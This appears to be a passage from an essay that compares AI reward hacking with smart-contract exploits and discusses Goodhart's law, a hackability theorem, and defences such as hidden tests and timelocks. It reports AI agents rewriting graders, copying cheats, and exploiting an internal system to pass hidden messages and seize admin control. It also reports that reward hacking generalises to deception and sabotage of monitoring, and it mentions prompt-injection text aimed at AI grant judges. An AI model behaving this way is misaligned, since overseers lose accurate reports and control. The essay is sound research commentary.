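The regressional kind occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so whoever picks the highest score also tends to pick a large error. None of the four rows depends mainly on this. But a borrower who searches a lender's list for the token the lender overvalues most exploits errors in the same way, even if he never moves a price.

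In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in normal conditions breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Governance takeovers fit this kind because the usual link between owning tokens and caring about the protocol breaks down when somebody borrows a majority of the tokens.

The causal kind occurs when somebody changes the proxy directly and leaves the goal as it was. For example, a teacher can alter her pupils' marks without teaching them anything. The first two rows are of this kind, because driving up a token's price doesn't make it easier for savers to sell their collateral. Price manipulation is also partly extremal, because a price that is accurate for one coin can be badly wrong for a large holding.

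A failure is adversarial if another agent with different aims causes it, which is true of all four rows. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be much use, and it doesn't distinguish between the cases here. Manheim and Garrabrant partly answer the objection by explaining that adversaries work through the other three kinds of failure. Transaction ordering remains an awkward fit, because a sandwich bot pushes the user's result down to the lowest value that still passes rather than inflating a measure.

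Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish adversaries who already had their own aims from people responding to an incentive the rule-maker created. They call the second a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A lending contract has elements of both, because traders already wanted money and the contract offers it. Training an AI system is closer to the cobra effect, because the reward shapes what the system tries to do.

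### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is almost never perfectly safe if an agent can choose any randomised policy. Their result depends on the way returns add up. Write F(s, a) for how often a policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for that action. Because this is a weighted sum, an agent that tosses a coin between two policies earns the average of their returns.

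If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant, they must share a best policy. Otherwise, switching from the best policy under one to the best policy under the other would raise one return and lower the other. They must share a worst policy for the same reason. If an agent follows the shared best policy with probability λ and the shared worst policy with probability 1 − λ, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1.

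Any other policy π therefore ties with one of these mixtures on the proxy, at λ = α, and with one on the true reward, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one measure and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, which means the two measures rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use a separate argument to extend the result to agents that randomise afresh at each step.

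In the cleaning robot example, where each room was worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that ignored the kitchen was unhackable as long as the robot simply chose which rooms to clean. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also randomise. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing, averages 1.2 on both measures, so it scores higher on the proxy despite being worth less to the owner.

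Restricting the available policies can remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But it doesn't help to allow only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

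A proxy can be hackable by the theorem's definition and still do no harm when maximised. In the example, a robot that maximised the proxy would always clean the attic and bedroom, which is worth 2, so the owner would lose nothing. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which proposed the looser definition based on normal behaviour, calls the strict one "clearly too restrictive". A smart contract's rule is safe in the sense that matters if no affordable strategy makes money at the depositors' expense, and a rule can meet that standard while failing the theorem's.

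Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting what an agent can do or how hard it optimises, because they can seldom write a perfect proxy. The contract record suggests the same. Voting snapshots, for example, limit what an agent can do by ruling out one strategy, but they leave the token count as crude a proxy as before.

### What AI systems have done

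METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on tests of programming and AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used another model to flag suspicious runs, looked at unusually high scores, and had people check the results. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research problems, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies at least 30 per cent of runs, and on one problem it cheated every time.

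METR suspects that this was partly because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different. Smart contract users can also read the rules that determine what they get.

In one run, METR asked o3 for a fast program, and the model looked up the correct answer that the grader had already calculated. In another, o3 changed how the grader compared answers, so that any answer counted as correct. By the tests used earlier for contracts, neither is clearly gaming. In the first run, o3 exploited a missing barrier, and in the second it did something closer to rewriting a contract than satisfying it. Skalse and colleagues count such tampering as a special case of reward hacking, so AI researchers use the term for much more than the narrow class of exploits in the table.

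Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found that studies disagree on whether stronger models generally cheat more.

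Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero summarises work that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though nobody fully understands why. Later research found gaps in the protection. The smart contract record has no equivalent finding, because exploits provide evidence about a contract's rules but little about how gaming those rules affects the person responsible.

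Cheating can also spread between AI agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of them using a single OpenAI model. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

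Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

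An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed agents how to pass. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats, 59 cheated anyway.

The results varied widely by model and setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of other agents. This gap almost disappeared when a new agent took over using written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, but all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

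A case at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can find the first cheat without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could change what the symbols in a theorem meant, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. This is closer to the Mango trade than most of METR's examples, because the checker correctly confirmed the statement as written, but the statement no longer meant what people wanted to know.

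### Where the comparison weakens

Training shapes an AI model's aims, while people who exploit smart contracts already have their own. This difference doesn't affect whether a rule is safe, since a faulty test passes the same code whatever the programmer wanted. METR also points out that models receive no reward during its evaluations. They apply habits from training to a rule that somebody else wrote, much as a trader brings existing habits to a protocol. But the difference does affect what designers can do, because a protocol's designers can only change the rule, while an AI developer can also change the agent, which can improve or worsen its behavior.

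People who exploit smart contracts usually know what the designers intended, and modern AI models often do too. After o3 cheated on one task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Earlier systems lacked this understanding. METR gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that had no concept of a race and circled around collecting points instead of finishing.

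Telling o3 what people wanted made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions, 19 of 20 when asked to use only the intended methods, and 14 of 20 when told not to reward hack. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the work as helping medical researchers. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. METR adds that o3 defended its solutions on some other tasks, and that models may treat a test as a game in which unconventional answers are welcome.

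Human testers had a cash incentive to score well on the same tasks as the models, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way models do. That contrasts sharply with DeFi, though the testers had simpler ways to cheat, and they were presumably less anonymous than a trader and had much less to gain.

A theft usually happens once, but training can reward the same hack many times. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gave o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as its training progressed. Thieves also repeat their attacks and copy one another's, including attacks on lenders, but a drained contract has no money left to steal and its owners find out. A faulty grader can go on rewarding a hack for as long as nobody checks, which makes the AI case worse.

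Contract losses are also public, while a reward hack may go unnoticed. METR compared two methods of detecting cheating on runs of an older Claude model. Of the five cases found, both methods caught two, one method alone caught another two, and the other alone caught one. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark. According to Rogero, the auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known answer. The ordinary score would not have revealed this.

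Reward hacking can go unnoticed, but so can smart contract exploits, since many victims of sandwich attacks never notice them. AI developers also have evidence that no exchange has about its traders, because models often write down their reasoning before they act. METR found that o3's written reasoning described its cheating quite openly.

Finally, the contract and AI records are both good evidence of how rules fail but much poorer evidence of how often they fail. The contract record consists mostly of successful exploits. Lists of thefts can show that an assumption failed somewhere, but they leave out failed attempts and badly written rules that nobody bothered to exploit. AI researchers can count every run, which makes figures like o3's 0.7 per cent possible, but their tasks aren't a fair sample of ordinary work. Vaid used problems that agents could pass only by cheating, and METR wrote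 mostly about o3 because it had many examples from that model.

### Which defences carry over?

Limits on payouts carry over only in part to AI systems. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising a proxy can do harm if the gap between the proxy and the goal has a long tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Otherwise, optimising the proxy tends to be merely useless. The errors in a lender's price feed can have a very long tail, as Nostra's did, and a cap on the loan protects savers from them because the money lost is the money paid out.

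Capping an AI system's score doesn't have the same effect. Many of METR's tasks have a maximum score of 1, and Vaid's agents could only pass or fail, but models cheated in both settings. The harm comes from code that doesn't work, and a lower maximum score wouldn't improve the code. The closer equivalent is a limit on what the system can do, such as how much it may spend or which computers it may use.

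Delay seems to work well in AI systems too, provided somebody uses the extra time. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent of its teammates cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, and 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team first, which is much like a timelock. Reversing the decision later helped less. A line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

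AI developers may find it easier than protocols to use a measure that the agent can't manipulate. A lending contract has to publish its rule and take its price from a market that borrowers can trade in, whereas a developer can hide the tests and run the grader on a separate computer. But an agent may still reach the tests or the grader. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. An agent's abilities determine which measures it can manipulate, and a new model can change those abilities as suddenly as flash loans changed what a trader could afford.

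Halting is easier in AI development, because a company can stop its own training run without asking thousands of strangers to agree. But the company still has to notice the problem and be willing to stop for long enough. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, first to pass messages and later to take administrative control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access and fixed the weaknesses but continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and they later attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other victims.

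Bad results are harder to undo outside a blockchain. A developer can discard whatever an agent did in an isolated test environment, but can't unsend an email the agent sent to someone. If training has already rewarded the behaviour, deleting the agent's work doesn't remove what the model learned, so the developer would have to go back to an earlier version of the model or train the behaviour out.

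Training reward hacking out of a model carries a risk that has no real parallel in DeFi. METR warns that if developers penalise the hacks they detect, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. It suggests using detected hacks to find and fix faults in the scoring program instead. Smart contract designers already do roughly this, because they can't retrain attackers.

A more radical idea is to replace the written rule with an AI judge that can recognise what the designers meant, as a loan officer might. According to Blockhead (2024), Buterin considered this the riskiest way to combine AI with blockchains and urged developers to "tread the most carefully". Blockworks' *It's Vitalik's birthday today* explains that he worried somebody could study how the judge works and learn to mislead it. Cryptography could hide the judge's workings, but parts of the model might then need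 200 times as much computation.

ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes a September 2025 post by Buterin. He wrote that if an AI system hands out funding, people will fill their applications with text designed to override its instructions, plus "gimme all the money". The AI's judgment would be another proxy, which applicants could influence directly through what they write.

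Buterin was more hopeful about AI as one check among several. In February 2026 he described the goal of security as minimising "the divergence between the user's intent, and the actual behavior of the system", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent*. Shibu reports in *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security* that Buterin compared this with early debates in AI safety about how to specify a goal. Since nobody can write down an intention completely, he wanted systems to ask for it in several overlapping ways and act only when the answers agree. A language model's guess about what the user meant could be one of those answers, but should never be the only one.

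Using several checks makes sense in both fields, but only if the checks fail for different reasons. The three exchanges Mango relied on for prices all failed for the same reason. Several AI monitors built on the same model could likewise all miss the same problems.
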